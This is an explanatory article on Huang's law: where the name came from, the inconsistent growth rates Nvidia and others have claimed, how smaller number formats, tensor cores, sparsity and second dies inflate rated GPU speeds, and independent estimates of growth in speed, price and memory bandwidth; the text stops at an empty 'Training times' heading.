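# Huang's law: the claim that AI chips improve faster than Moore's law

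## What Huang's law claims and who named it

Huang's law is the claim that the performance of graphics processors on artificial intelligence (AI) work grows much faster than Moore's law would predict. It is named after Jensen Huang, chief executive and co-founder of Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that AI systems run on. The law has no fixed wording, and since 2018 Huang, Nvidia's chief scientist Bill Dally and several journalists have given different rates of improvement. The fastest rate implies that performance doubles more than twice as often as the slowest does.

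### Chips, transistors and speed

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that does many simple calculations in parallel. This suits drawing images, which repeats the same arithmetic for millions of pixels. It also suits neural networks, which mostly multiply large tables of numbers, both in training (setting a model's parameters from data) and in inference (running the finished model). A central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose chip in an ordinary computer, does fewer calculations at once but is better at long sequences of steps that depend on earlier results.

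Engineers measure arithmetic speed in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where each operation is a single addition or multiplication. On a keynote slide, Nvidia rated Volta, its 2017 GPU, at 120 trillion FLOP/s (120 TFLOP/s). That is peak performance, the chip's theoretical maximum speed, which real programs seldom reach.

Moore's law is about how many transistors, or tiny switches, a chip contains, not how fast it runs. According to PC Gamer's *Nvidia CEO says Moore's Law is dead and GPUs will replace CPUs*, Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed in 1965 that this number had been doubling every year and expected that to continue for another decade. HotHardware's *Advancing AI And 'Huang's Law' Could Be Why NVIDIA Moved To Acquire Arm* dates the familiar version, a doubling every two years, to Moore's 1975 revision.

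The link to speed came from Dennard scaling, a rule that Robert Dennard of IBM and co-authors set out in 1974. If engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor by about 30 per cent and lower its voltage in proportion, twice as many transistors fit in the same area, each draws about half the power, and each switches about 40 per cent faster. The chip therefore runs faster without getting hotter.

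This stopped working around 2006, according to The Chip Letter, a newsletter about the chip industry. Operating voltages no longer fell in step with transistor dimensions, as the chip designer Arm explains on its blog, so packing transistors more tightly also concentrated more heat. Transistor counts kept rising, but the speed of a CPU on a single sequence of instructions did not keep up. On the Nvidia slide, that speed grows 1.5-fold a year in the earlier decades and only 1.1-fold a year later.

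More recently, growth in transistor counts has slowed as well. Koomey (2026), in *What's next for computing?*, plotted the average number of transistors on a CPU for every year from 1975 to 2025 against a line that doubles every two years, and concluded that Moore's law is "definitely slowing". The data come from a processor database that Koomey's firm has been building with colleagues at MIT. The graph covers only CPUs, so it doesn't show how fast transistor counts on GPUs have grown.

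### From "supercharged law" to Huang's law

Before Volta came out, Huang predicted an era of "hyper Moore's Law" progress, according to The Next Platform's *Nvidia CEO's "Hyper-Moore's Law" Vision for Future Supercomputers*. The version of the claim that became widely used dates from his keynote at Nvidia's GPU Technology Conference in San Jose on 27 March 2018. In the passage that The Chip Letter transcribes, he said Nvidia's GPUs had sped up a set of molecular dynamics simulations 25-fold in five years, where Moore's law would have given 10-fold, and he called this "a supercharged law".

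Molecular dynamics is the simulation of how atoms move. The figure probably comes from a chart in Nvidia's recap of the conference that plots measured performance from 2013 to 2018 on eight scientific programs. Some of them simulate molecules, and others simulate particle physics or seismic waves. None trains or runs a neural network. The first evidence for Huang's law, now treated as a claim about AI chips, was therefore a speed-up in conventional scientific computing.

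The claim had a name within days. Tekla Perry covered the speech for *IEEE Spectrum*, the magazine of the engineering association IEEE, and announced the article on the discussion site Slashdot on 2 April in *Move Over Moore's Law, Make Way For Huang's Law* (Perry, 2018). Perry remarked in the article that Huang had not used the name and would presumably leave that to others. A day later, Fudzilla repeated the name in *Move over Moore's Law* (2018) but doubted that it would catch on. Fudzilla left out the simulations and reported only that Nvidia's GPUs were 25 times faster than five years earlier.

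On 7 April the machine-learning researcher Bharath Ramsundar adopted the name in *The Advent of Huang's Law* and credited *Spectrum* with it. Ramsundar (2018) recalled hearing Huang make a similar case at Stanford a couple of years earlier and discounting it because Nvidia had a strong financial reason to make it. Ramsundar's view changed partly because programs written in TensorFlow, Google's deep-learning library, ran faster on each new GPU and each new release of the library without being rewritten. Ramsundar still thought the data too limited to promise anything like the fifty-year run of Moore's law.

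The name became widely known in September 2020 through a *Wall Street Journal* column by Christopher Mims. "I call it Huang's Law," Mims wrote, and in the passage reproduced by The Chip Letter, he defined it as AI chips more than doubling in performance every two years. This definition made the law about AI. Mims also cited Dally's figure that Nvidia's chips had become 317 times faster at "an important class of AI calculations" between November 2012 and May 2020. That is more than a doubling every year, so the column contained two versions of the law, one with performance doubling about twice as often as the other.

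Some accounts treat Mims as the inventor of the term because of the words "I call it". HotHardware does so outright, and ETCentric's *With Arm Purchase, Nvidia May Dominate AI Edge Computing* (2020) describes the *Journal* as "dubbing" it. But Mims was not the first to print it. Perry's headline, Fudzilla's report and Ramsundar's essay all appeared almost two and a half years before his column. In *Heeding Huang's Law*, a September 2023 post on Nvidia's company blog, Merritt names *Spectrum* as the first to use the label and the *Journal* as the paper that popularised it. The phrase is an obvious one, so Mims may well have come up with it independently.

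Within days, Joel Hruska of the technology site ExtremeTech argued that no such law existed, because the gains could not have happened without Moore's law and eight years of data was too little to establish one. In the article, as quoted by The Chip Letter, he proposed waiting a decade to see whether the law was still "a real thing in 2030". In December 2020, Merritt's *NVIDIA Chief Scientist Highlights New AI Research in GTC Keynote* presented Huang's law as a prediction that GPUs "will double AI performance every year", although the original remark, made less than three years earlier, had been about past simulations.

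### One name, several growth rates

Claims that cover different spans of time are easier to compare when each is converted into a doubling time, the time a steadily growing quantity takes to double. A quantity that grows by a factor *r* over *t* years has a doubling time of *t* × ln 2 / ln *r*. For the 2018 claim, this is 5 × 0.693 / 3.219 = 1.08 years, or about 13 months.

Three later versions of the claim differ in the size of the gain or the period it covers. At Hot Chips, an annual gathering of chip engineers, Dally said in 2023 that a single Nvidia GPU had become 1,000 times faster at inference in about a decade. Huang said in the 2024 keynote that the thousand-fold gain had taken eight years, according to AIwire's *The Generative AI Future Is Now, Nvidia's Huang Says* (2024). Dally (2026) gave a figure of 5,000-fold in 12 years in the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* at the National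 University of Singapore, with most of the gain coming from changes in chip design rather than smaller transistors.

| Year of claim | Claim | What the figure covers | Reported by | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 25-fold in 5 years | Molecular dynamics simulations | The Chip Letter | 1.08 years |
| 2020 | More than double every 2 years | AI chips in general (Mims's definition) | The Chip Letter | Under 2 years |
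| 2020 | 317-fold, November 2012 to May 2020 | A class of AI calculations on Nvidia chips | The Chip Letter | 0.90 years |
| 2020 | Double every year | AI performance of GPUs, as a prediction | Merritt | 1 year |
| 2023 | 1,000-fold in about 10 years | Inference on one GPU | Merritt | 1.00 years |
| 2024 | 1,000-fold in 8 years | "Computing", with no task named | AIwire | 0.80 years |
| 2026 | 5,000-fold in 12 years | One GPU | Dally | 0.98 years |

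These claims predict very different growth over a decade. Doubling every two years gives 32-fold growth, while the 2024 rate gives about 5,600-fold. A chip line only slightly ahead of Moore's law would satisfy Mims's definition, so evidence that refuted the 2024 version might not refute Mims's. Dally's three figures all give doubling times near one year, but they don't confirm one another. Each measures from Kepler, the generation of chips Nvidia released in 2012, so the later figures include the growth already counted in the earlier ones.

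The baseline for Moore's law also varies. In 2018 Huang put it at 10-fold in five years, which implies a doubling every 18 months and matches neither Moore's 1965 rate nor his 1975 one. A doubling every two years gives only 5.7-fold in five years, so Huang's error made Nvidia's 25-fold gain look smaller by comparison. Nvidia's own Volta slide shows GPU computing growing 1.5-fold a year, or 7.6-fold in five years, which is slower than the Moore's law rate Huang used the following spring.

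Huang kept the 10-fold baseline for Moore's law in 2024 but has since lowered it. The AI Corner's *NVIDIA's CEO handed Stanford students the playbook for the next 10 years* quotes him comparing a 50-fold gain in two years with 2-fold for Moore's law. Nvidia's *Transcript* (2026) of the March keynote puts Moore's law at about 1.5-fold per chip generation, or a doubling every 3.4 years if a generation lasts two years. Koomey's data give some reason to lower the baseline, but the leads over Moore's law that Huang claimed in 2018 and 2026 can't be compared directly because they use different baselines.

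### What a test has to fix

Checking Huang's law against data requires first choosing a task. A chip that simulates molecules 25 times faster may not run a language model 25 times faster, and training and inference place different demands on the hardware.

The number format matters about as much. A chip can store a number in 32, 16, 8 or 4 bits, and fewer bits make arithmetic faster but less precise. Dally's Singapore comparison starts with 32-bit arithmetic on Kepler and ends with a 4-bit format on Blackwell, Nvidia's 2024 GPU generation. The 5,000-fold gain therefore compares two different operations. The comparison is fair if the less precise arithmetic does the job equally well, which a count of FLOP/s doesn't measure.

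The size of the gain also depends on whether it is measured per chip, per rack of chips or per dollar. In 2018 Huang also cited AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012. Training it had taken six days on two of Nvidia's GTX 580 cards and took 18 minutes on the new DGX-2 server, a speedup of roughly 500 times according to Fudzilla. But the DGX-2 contained 16 GPUs, so the gain per GPU was nearer 60 times. The server also cost $399,000, according to Nvidia's recap. A reader who commented under Perry's notice put that at 500 times the price of the two old cards, which would mean the cost of training AlexNet had barely changed.

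The unit of comparison has grown since. In the 2026 keynote, Nvidia credited its newest platform, Vera Rubin, with 40 million times more compute than the company offered ten years before. But Nvidia rates its eight-GPU machine of 2016 at 170 TFLOP/s and a 72-GPU Vera Rubin rack at 3.6 million TFLOP/s, a ratio of about 21,000. The remaining factor of about 1,900 presumably comes from counting many racks together, which reflects how much hardware customers can buy and connect. Even "one GPU" is not a constant unit, because Blackwell joins two full-sized pieces of silicon that Nvidia sells as one GPU.

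Last, the period needs a fixed start and end. HotHardware's *You've Heard Of Moore's Law For CPUs* traces the 2023 figure to a comparison of the Kepler-generation K20X with the H100, and describes the result as a thousand-fold gain every ten years. The Chip Letter counts 11 years for the same gain, which raises the doubling time from 1.0 to 1.1 years. The choice of starting point probably matters more than the extra year. Dally told the Singapore audience that Nvidia had designed Kepler for graphics and scientific computing, not deep learning. Part of the growth since 2012 is therefore the one-time gain from starting to build for AI, and a series that begins with a later chip leaves that part out.

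## Nvidia's single-chip figures and what produced the gains

Dally's thousand-fold gain is the ratio between the peak performance of two chips. Nvidia rates the K20X of 2012 at 3.94 trillion operations per second and the H100 of 2022 at 4,000 trillion. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023), the slides for the Hot Chips talk, labelled the comparison "single-chip inference performance", but the values are rated speeds, not measurements of a neural network running. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) added Blackwell's B200 at 20,000 trillion, which makes the gain 5,000-fold. The figure Dally gave in Singapore in May 2026 therefore dates from November 2024.

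| Chip | Rated speed (trillion operations per second) | Gain over previous chip | Number format | Process technology | New feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K20X (2012) | 3.94 | – | FP32 | 28 nm | – |
| M40 (2015) | 6.84 | 1.7 | FP32 | 28 nm | – |
| P100 (2016) | 21.2 | 3.1 | FP16 | 16 nm | – |
| V100 (2017) | 125 | 5.9 | FP16 | 16 nm | Tensor cores |
| Quadro RTX 8000 (2018) | 261 | 2.1 | 8-bit integers | 16 nm | – |
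| A100 (2020) | 1,248 | 4.8 | 8-bit integers | 7 nm | Structured sparsity |
| H100 (2022) | 4,000 | 3.2 | FP8 | 5 nm | – |
| B200 (2024) | 20,000 | 5.0 | FP4 | 4 nm | Two dies |

The figure of 317 in Mims's 2020 column is the A100's 1,248 divided by the K20X's 3.94. The "important class of AI calculations" was therefore 8-bit arithmetic on the A100, rated on the assumption that half the weights are zero, and the baseline was 32-bit arithmetic on the K20X.

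### Dally's breakdown

Dally credits four changes for the gain up to the H100 and adds a fifth for Blackwell, the second die (piece of silicon) in each GPU. The factors multiply to 1,000 for the H100 and 4,800 for the B200.

| Source of the gain | Factor up to the H100 | Share | Factor up to the B200 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 16 | 40% | 32 | 41% |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 | 37% | 12.5 | 30% |
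| Process technology | 2.5 | 13% | 3 | 13% |
| Structured sparsity | 2 | 10% | 2 | 8% |
| Second die | – | – | 2 | 8% |

The shares are calculated with logarithms because the gains multiply. A factor *f* accounts for ln *f* / ln *G* of a total gain *G*, so two successive doublings each account for half of a fourfold gain. Process technology contributed a factor of 2.5 to the 1,000-fold gain up to the H100, so its share is 0.916 / 6.908, or 13 per cent. The Chip Letter put the share at 1/40. Dividing 2.5 by 1,000 would give 1/400, but plain division is the wrong method here because it would credit all four factors together with only 3 per cent of the gain.

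The breakdown is approximate. Dally also says that Nvidia's chips became 1,250 times more energy-efficient over the 12 years, so a GPU that is 5,000 times as fast must draw about four times the power. The second die can account for a doubling of power, but nothing in the breakdown explains the remaining doubling. Dally says that formats, instructions, process technology and sparsity save energy per operation, but their gains multiply to 2,400, nearly twice the efficiency gain he states.

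### Fewer bits per number

A chip multiplies two numbers much as a person does long multiplication, combining every bit of one with every bit of the other. Halving the number of bits in each therefore cuts the work to about a quarter. Dally's slides include figures from the engineer Mark Horowitz for an older, 45-nanometre process. Multiplying two 32-bit integers takes 3.1 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), and multiplying two 8-bit integers takes 0.2, about a sixteenth as much. For floating-point numbers, going from 32 bits to 16 cuts the energy from 3.7 picojoules to 1.1 and the area of the circuit to about a fifth. Heat limits how much of a chip can run at once, so engineers can run more multiplications in parallel when each one uses less energy.

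The step from 8 bits to 4 has brought a smaller gain. Nvidia rates the B200 at 10,000 TFLOP/s in FP8 and 20,000 in FP4, so Dally's factor for number formats rose from 16 to 32. Under the square rule, it would have risen to 64.

Lower precision reduces memory traffic less than it reduces the work of arithmetic, because the amount of data moved shrinks only in proportion to the number of bits. When a language model writes text for a single user, the chip must read all the model's weights (its parameters) from memory for every token, or word fragment, so it spends much of its time waiting for data. Going from 32 bits to 4 cuts that traffic eightfold at best, so the 32-fold gain in Dally's breakdown overstates the improvement such a user would notice.

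Four bits can encode only 16 values. In FP4 these are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a plus or minus sign. NVFP4, the version Nvidia introduced with Blackwell, makes so few values usable by storing an 8-bit scale factor with every 16 numbers, so each group has its own range. The scale factors add half a bit per number, for a total of about 4.5 bits.

Clipping, which caps the size of the largest weights, can improve accuracy further. Most weights are close to zero, but a scale that covers the few largest ones leaves wide gaps between the values it can represent near zero. Clipping makes those few weights wrong but the rest more accurate. In the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, Dally said the best cut-off makes four bits almost as good as six.

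### More work per instruction

Before a GPU calculates anything, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it and collect the numbers to work on. Dally estimates that this takes about 30 picojoules. A single multiply-add, the most arithmetic that one Kepler instruction could perform for each piece of data, takes 1.5 picojoules at 16-bit precision. About 95 per cent of the energy therefore goes on preparation.

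Nvidia responded by packing more arithmetic into each instruction. It first added an instruction that does four multiplications and four additions using 6 picojoules. In 2017 it introduced the tensor core with Volta. The tensor core multiplies two four-by-four matrices and adds the result to a third, which takes 128 operations (64 multiplications and 64 additions) and uses 110 picojoules. Including the 30 picojoules needed to prepare each instruction, energy per operation falls from 15.8 picojoules for the multiply-add to 4.5 for the eight-operation instruction and 1.1 for the tensor core. The total saving is about 14-fold, close to the 12.5-fold gain in Dally's breakdown.

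Nvidia can't repeat this gain. Dally says the overhead on current GPUs is about 11 per cent, so removing all of it would make a chip only about 1.1 times as efficient as it is now.

### Sparsity, smaller transistors and a second die

Many weights in a trained network are close to zero and matter little. To use structured sparsity, engineers set two weights in every group of four to zero and train the network a little more, so that the remaining weights make up for the missing ones. The chip stores only the non-zero weights and their positions, and picks out the inputs that match them. It does half the multiplications, but Nvidia counts the skipped ones in the rated speed. The H100 is rated at 2,000 TFLOP/s in FP8 without sparsity and 4,000 with it.

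An ordinary network has few zeros among its weights, so it doesn't get this doubling. A network whose zeros fall in the wrong places, such as three in one group of four weights and one in the next, doesn't get it either. Pruning a network after it has been trained also can't speed up its training.

Between Kepler and Blackwell, Nvidia moved from a process named 28 nanometres to one named 4 nanometres, which suggests a sevenfold improvement. Dally attributes only a threefold gain in performance per watt to process technology, and notes that the spacing of the metal wires shrank by slightly less than a factor of three. Because spacing is a length, shrinking it threefold in both directions could fit up to nine times as many circuits into the same area, and tensor cores need that room. Measured by the number of transistors, as Moore's law is, process technology probably contributed more than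 Dally's factor suggests.

The second die is the easiest factor to discount. Dally told the Singapore audience that Nvidia had "cheated a little bit" by calling the two dies one GPU, and that the 5,000-fold gain is "really 2,500". The adjustment matters most for the latest step, from the H100 to the B200. The B200's rating is five times the H100's, but FP4 accounts for one doubling and the second die for another. In FP8, each B200 die is only 1.25 times as fast as the H100, which was released two years earlier.

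### The Computex series

In June 2024, at the Computex trade show in Taipei, Huang gave figures for his claim of a thousand-fold gain in eight years. According to IoT World Today, they were 19 TFLOP/s for Pascal GPUs in 2016 and 20,000 TFLOP/s for Blackwell. The Next Platform's *Nvidia Unfolds GPU, Interconnect Roadmaps Out To 2027* (2024) gives the ratio as 1,053 and attributes a factor of four to the switch from FP16 to FP4. Without the switch, the gain is 263-fold. That figure still includes the gains from sparsity, which Pascal lacked, and from Blackwell's second die.

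| Comparison, 2016 to 2024 | Gain | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Huang's figures | 1,053 | 0.80 years |
| Same number format | 263 | 1.00 years |
| Same format, no sparsity | 132 | 1.14 years |
| Same format, no sparsity, one die | 66 | 1.32 years |
| Doubling every two years | 16 | 2.00 years |

Even the strictest version is about four times what a doubling every two years would give. But much of that lead comes from starting with the P100, the last chip in Dally's series without tensor cores. The V100 followed a year later and was about six times as fast in the same format. One Blackwell die without sparsity reaches 1,250 TFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, 10 times the V100's 125. A doubling every two years would have given an 11-fold gain over the seven years between them.

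On this measure, Nvidia's lead over Moore's law came entirely from the introduction of tensor cores. The biggest jump in the series came between 2016 and 2017, so starting in either year biases the comparison. If both Blackwell dies count as one chip, the gain since the V100 is 20-fold, or a doubling every 1.6 years. None of these comparisons corrects for the extra power that newer GPUs draw.

### Whether four-bit arithmetic does the same job

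Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, object to treating FP16 and FP4 as one series. They point out that chips can do less with the smaller formats, and say that mixing formats gives a growth rate nearly double their own estimate. They also find it implausible that formats can keep using fewer bits.

How much the mixing misleads depends on the task. For inference, the case for FP4 is fairly strong. Nvidia reports that NVFP4 meets the accuracy requirements of MLPerf, an industry benchmark, on several language models, including DeepSeek-R1 and the largest version of Llama 3.1. Training is harder because it adjusts weights in many small steps, and rounding errors can build up. At the 2024 workshop where he showed the 5,000-fold chart, Dally acknowledged that precision is harder to reduce in training, according to the proceedings,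 the National Academies' *Implications of Artificial Intelligence–Related Data Center Electricity Use and Emissions* (2025).

Nvidia has since tested 4-bit training on a language model with 12 billion parameters, using 10 trillion tokens of data. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) compares the result with the same model trained in FP8, an 8-bit format. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the 4-bit model scored 62.58 per cent and the 8-bit model 62.62. The 4-bit model did slightly better in mathematics (86.88 against 86.20) and worse in coding (56.67 against 59.52), though the researchers suspect the coding gap is partly noise. The 4-bit model's loss, a measure of prediction error, stayed within 1 per cent of the 8-bit model's for most of the run and ended slightly more than 1.5 per cent higher.

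Parts of the model still used more than 4 bits during training. Linear layers do most of the matrix multiplication, and the researchers kept 16 per cent of them in a 16-bit format. They also kept higher precision for attention, the part of the model that relates tokens to one another. Training broke down when they put every linear layer into FP4. To limit errors, they rounded some values up or down at random, so that the errors cancelled out on average, and spread unusually large values across their neighbours. Removing either technique made the loss worse.

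These exceptions reduce the speedup. The B200 generation runs FP4 at four times the speed of 16-bit arithmetic. If 16 per cent of the work in the linear layers stays at 16 bits, those layers run 1 / (0.16 + 0.84/4) = 2.7 times as fast, and attention runs no faster. The researchers focused on accuracy and did not report how much time the format saved.

*What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (October 2026) compares 4-bit training recipes on models with 8 billion and 30 billion parameters, trained on up to 1 trillion tokens. The best recipe came closer to the loss of 16-bit training than any earlier 4-bit result at that scale, but it still needed higher precision in some layers. Del Sozzo and colleagues' objection is therefore stronger for training than for inference, where 4-bit numbers now replace 16-bit ones with little loss of accuracy.

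### Hruska's objections

Hruska (2020) argued in *There's No Such Thing as 'Huang's Law'* that Nvidia's gains depended on Moore's law, because most of the jumps on Dally's chart coincided with a new process technology. That depends on how one classifies the V100. Dally puts it on the same 16-nanometre process as the P100, while Hruska counts it as a move to a new one. Under Dally's classification, chips that stayed on the same process contributed a factor of 21 to the 317-fold gain up to 2020, and chips that moved to a new process contributed a factor of 15. Under Hruska's, the factors are 3.6 and 87.

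Timing is weak evidence in any case, since Nvidia often introduces new formats and features together with a new process. The Chip Letter replies that Huang's law depends only partly on Moore's law and that the gains would have been dramatic without it. Dally's factors support this, since excluding process technology still leaves a 400-fold gain up to the H100. But this figure probably overstates what Nvidia could have achieved without Moore's law, because some of the other improvements needed the extra transistors.

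Hruska also objected to the short record, noting that only the last three or four years of chips had been much use for AI. The rapid growth in rated speed has since continued, with a 16-fold rise between the A100 in 2020 and the B200 in 2024, or a doubling every year. But FP4 and the second die each account for one of those four doublings. The remaining fourfold gain is a doubling every two years, the same rate as Moore's law.

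His last objection was that chip designers were using up the easy gains and would run out of smaller formats. Dally largely agreed about past sources of gains, telling the 2024 workshop that number formats and complex instructions were mostly exhausted and that the next gains would come from sparsity. In Singapore he was more optimistic about formats and saw room for "a bunch of doublings" below four bits. Going from four bits to one takes only two halvings, though Dally noted that coding schemes can store a symbol in less than one bit on average. These schemes save memory, but a chip would normally have to decode the numbers before multiplying them.

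Dally's other proposals are more modest or less certain. One is to use logarithmic formats, which store a number as an exponent that can include a fraction, so multiplying two numbers only requires adding their exponents. With four bits, the worst rounding error is 9 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for floating point. But adding numbers in this format is awkward, and Dally concedes that it has not caught on because floating point is almost as good.

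Dally wants to take sparsity further by skipping more than half the weights and also skipping zeros in the activations, the values that pass between layers. "We're not done with sparsity," he said in 2023, according to Merritt's *Wide Horizons*. But he has also described years of failed attempts to exploit irregular zeros, which led Nvidia to settle on the rigid two-in-four pattern.

A test chip from Nvidia's research group suggests there is room for further gains. Using 4-bit numbers and matrices in which half the entries were zero, it reached 95.6 trillion operations per second per watt, about ten times the figure Dally gives for the H100. The chip is only 0.153 square millimetres and achieved this at its lowest voltage, where circuits run slowly, so a full GPU would probably fall well short. In his 2024 slides, Dally forecast a further tenfold gain in hardware efficiency from sparsity,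 number formats and data movement, but gave no date. The Chip Letter proposes a weaker law that fits these prospects, under which AI chips still improve faster than Moore's law but by a shrinking margin.

Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, doesn't yet show the margin shrinking. Nvidia rates it at 35,000 TFLOP/s for training in NVFP4, 3.5 times Blackwell. That implies 10,000 TFLOP/s for Blackwell, half the rating on Dally's chart, presumably because the lower figure leaves out sparsity. Rubin achieves this gain without a smaller number format, but part of it may come from giving more of the chip to 4-bit arithmetic. Nvidia had already moved in that direction with the GB300, a later version of Blackwell that runs FP4 at six times the speed of 16-bit arithmetic, up from four times. If Rubin continues the shift, its gain in 8-bit or 16-bit work will be smaller than 3.5-fold.

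## Independent studies of chip data, prices and timed workloads

Nvidia's comparisons depend heavily on which two chips they start and end with. Del Sozzo and colleagues at MIT instead fitted a trend to 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs, from the Tesla C870 of 2007 to the B300 of 2025. They used each chip's peak performance and treated each number format separately. They modelled speed after *t* years as α × e^(β*t*), which gives annual growth of e^β − 1 and a doubling time of ln 2 / β.

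FP16 speed grew 62.3 per cent a year, doubling every 1.43 years, and FP32 speed grew 51.4 per cent a year, doubling every 1.67 years. Moore's law, taken as a doubling every two years, is growth of 41 per cent a year. Over a decade, the FP16 rate makes a chip about 127 times as fast, compared with 32 times at the Moore's law rate and 1,000 times in Dally's 2023 figure. On this measure, GPUs beat Moore's law by a factor of about four per decade, while Dally's figure implies a factor of about 30.

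When Del Sozzo and colleagues kept only the best GPU of each year, FP16 growth rose to 68.7 per cent. They note that this is slightly below the rate at which Intel's desktop processors improved in the late 1990s, when Dennard scaling still worked.

Neither series holds the number format completely fixed. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs had no FP16 circuits before 2016, so the older chips enter the FP16 series at their FP32 speed. That fairly records the speed users could get, but it means the trend includes one switch from 32 bits to 16. Removing one doubling to account for the switch lowers the annual growth rate over the 18 years from 62 per cent to about 56. The FP32 series has a similar flaw, because from 2020 it uses tensor-core speeds in TF32, a format that keeps only 19 bits.

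Tensor cores matter more than either switch. By Nvidia's ratings, FP16 speed rose only about 18-fold in the eight years from the V100 to the B300, doubling every 1.9 years. As in the Computex series, most of the lead over Moore's law dates from 2017 or earlier.

### Why Epoch AI finds slower growth

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, gets a much lower figure. *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* (Rahman, 2024) puts the growth of 16-bit performance at 36 per cent a year, slower than Moore's law. A later Epoch estimate, quoted in The Chip Letter's *There's a new law going on*, is 32 per cent a year for 2008 to 2025.

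Part of the gap comes from the choice of chips. Rahman used more than 170 AI accelerators from several makers, including Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Epoch AI includes any chip that developers used to train a notable model, and others clearly made for machine learning. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that this gives rarely used devices a lot of weight.

The treatment of tensor cores probably matters more. Epoch plots the 16-bit speed of a GPU's ordinary circuits and that of its tensor cores as two separate series, so the jump that came with tensor cores appears as a gap between the two lines and doesn't make either line steeper. Del Sozzo and colleagues combine the two because both kinds of circuit share space on the chip, and Nvidia can shrink one to make room for the other.

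Their method better describes how much faster AI hardware has become, since developers use tensor cores wherever they can. But it makes a one-time jump look like 18 years of steady growth. The 18-fold gain since 2017 equals growth of 44 per cent a year, which is closer to Epoch's rate than to MIT's.

### The memory bandwidth gap

Memory has improved far more slowly than arithmetic. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory bandwidth grew 22.6 per cent a year, doubling every 3.4 years. Since 2016 Nvidia has fitted its main data-centre GPUs with high-bandwidth memory, which has a very wide connection to the processor. Even among GPUs with this memory, bandwidth grew only 26.8 per cent a year.

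At these rates, the number of calculations a GPU can do for each byte it reads rises about 17-fold per decade. More and more programs will therefore leave the arithmetic circuits idle until data arrives. This already happens when a GPU generates text for a single user, and GPU hardware has improved more slowly than Moore's law for that task. Smaller number formats make up some of the difference.

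Rubin goes against the trend by improving memory bandwidth more than arithmetic speed. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that Rubin has 2.8 times the memory bandwidth of the later version of Blackwell, while its tensor cores are only twice as fast in FP8 and FP4. Rubin can also store each weight as a 3-bit index into a table of eight values shared by 512 weights, which takes about 3.1 bits per weight. The chip still multiplies in FP8, so this format reduces memory traffic but doesn't speed up the arithmetic.

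### Performance per dollar

Newer GPUs also cost more. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that launch prices rose 14.8 per cent a year, and 22.7 per cent for the best GPU of each year. FP16 speed per dollar grew 40.8 per cent a year, so it doubled almost exactly every two years, no faster than Moore's law. The calculation leaves out about a third of the chips for lack of price data. Nvidia doesn't usually publish a retail price for its top data-centre GPUs, and large customers negotiate their own.

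The power rating of the best GPU rose from 171 watts in 2007 to 1,100 watts in 2025, a slower increase than in price. Among these top chips, FP16 speed per watt doubled every 1.57 years, so operators limited by electricity have gained more than those limited by budget.

In 2022 Epoch AI analysed 470 GPUs from Nvidia, AMD and Intel released between 2006 and 2021, and found that 32-bit FLOP/s per dollar doubled every 2.46 years. It compared this with a doubling every 1.08 years, derived from Huang's remark about a 25-fold improvement, and called Huang's law "strongly overstated". Rising prices explain little of the shortfall, since speed alone doubled every 2.31 years. But the study measured 32-bit arithmetic across a broad range of GPUs, whereas Huang had been talking about timed simulations. It is also weak evidence about current AI chips, because its data end before Hopper and it left out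 the gains from smaller number formats.

For each quarter from 2023 to 2025, Epoch AI's 2026 analysis divided the total performance of the AI chips sold by the amount spent on them, in constant 2025 dollars. Performance per dollar grew 49 per cent a year, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 36 to 66 per cent. Growth was only 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then roughly 100 per cent a year as buyers switched to Blackwell chips. The data cover three years and one major change of chip generation, which is a short record for judging a trend.

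Epoch measured performance with Total Processing Performance, a metric from US export controls that multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in the format. If halving the bits doubles the speed, the result stays the same, so switching to a smaller format does not count as a gain. NVIDIA's specifications for the GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs, follow this pattern. The rack is rated at 1.44 million TFLOP/s in FP4, 720,000 in FP8 and 360,000 in FP16, and multiplying each rating by its number of bits gives 5.76 million.

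The higher speed and lower bit length don't cancel out for the GB300, which runs FP4 at six times its 16-bit speed instead of four times. Its Total Processing Performance is therefore 1.5 times as high in FP4 as in FP16. Epoch seems to have used the FP4 value, because it puts the GB300 at roughly 200 times the performance of the P100. That is closer to the FP4 ratio of 177 than to the 16-bit ratio of 118.

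This matters because the GB300 accounted for more than half of spending by the end of 2025. Cutting the GB300's performance per dollar by a third and refitting the trend to Epoch's quarterly figures lowers growth from 49 to about 40 per cent a year.

Changes in what people buy also move the average. The H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed to comply with export controls, accounted for 11 per cent of spending in early 2025 and none by the end of the year, which raised the average without any chip improving. Profit margins also affect performance per dollar. In Epoch's data, Google's TPU v6e offers 2.5 times the GB300's performance per dollar, but Epoch prices the TPU at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while the GB300's price includes Nvidia's profit.

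| Measure | Source | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 speed, Nvidia data-centre GPUs | Del Sozzo and colleagues | 62% | 1.43 years |
| 16-bit speed, many makers, tensor cores separate | Rahman | 36% | 2.3 years |
| Memory bandwidth | Del Sozzo and colleagues | 23% | 3.4 years |
| FP16 speed per dollar | Del Sozzo and colleagues | 41% | 2.0 years |
| 32-bit speed per dollar, 2006 to 2021 | Epoch AI | 33% | 2.46 years |
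| Total Processing Performance per dollar, 2023 to 2025 | Epoch AI | 49% | 1.7 years |
| The same, with the GB300 at its 16-bit value | Calculated from Epoch AI's data | 40% | 2.0 years |
| Doubling every two years | – | 41% | 2.0 years |

### Training times

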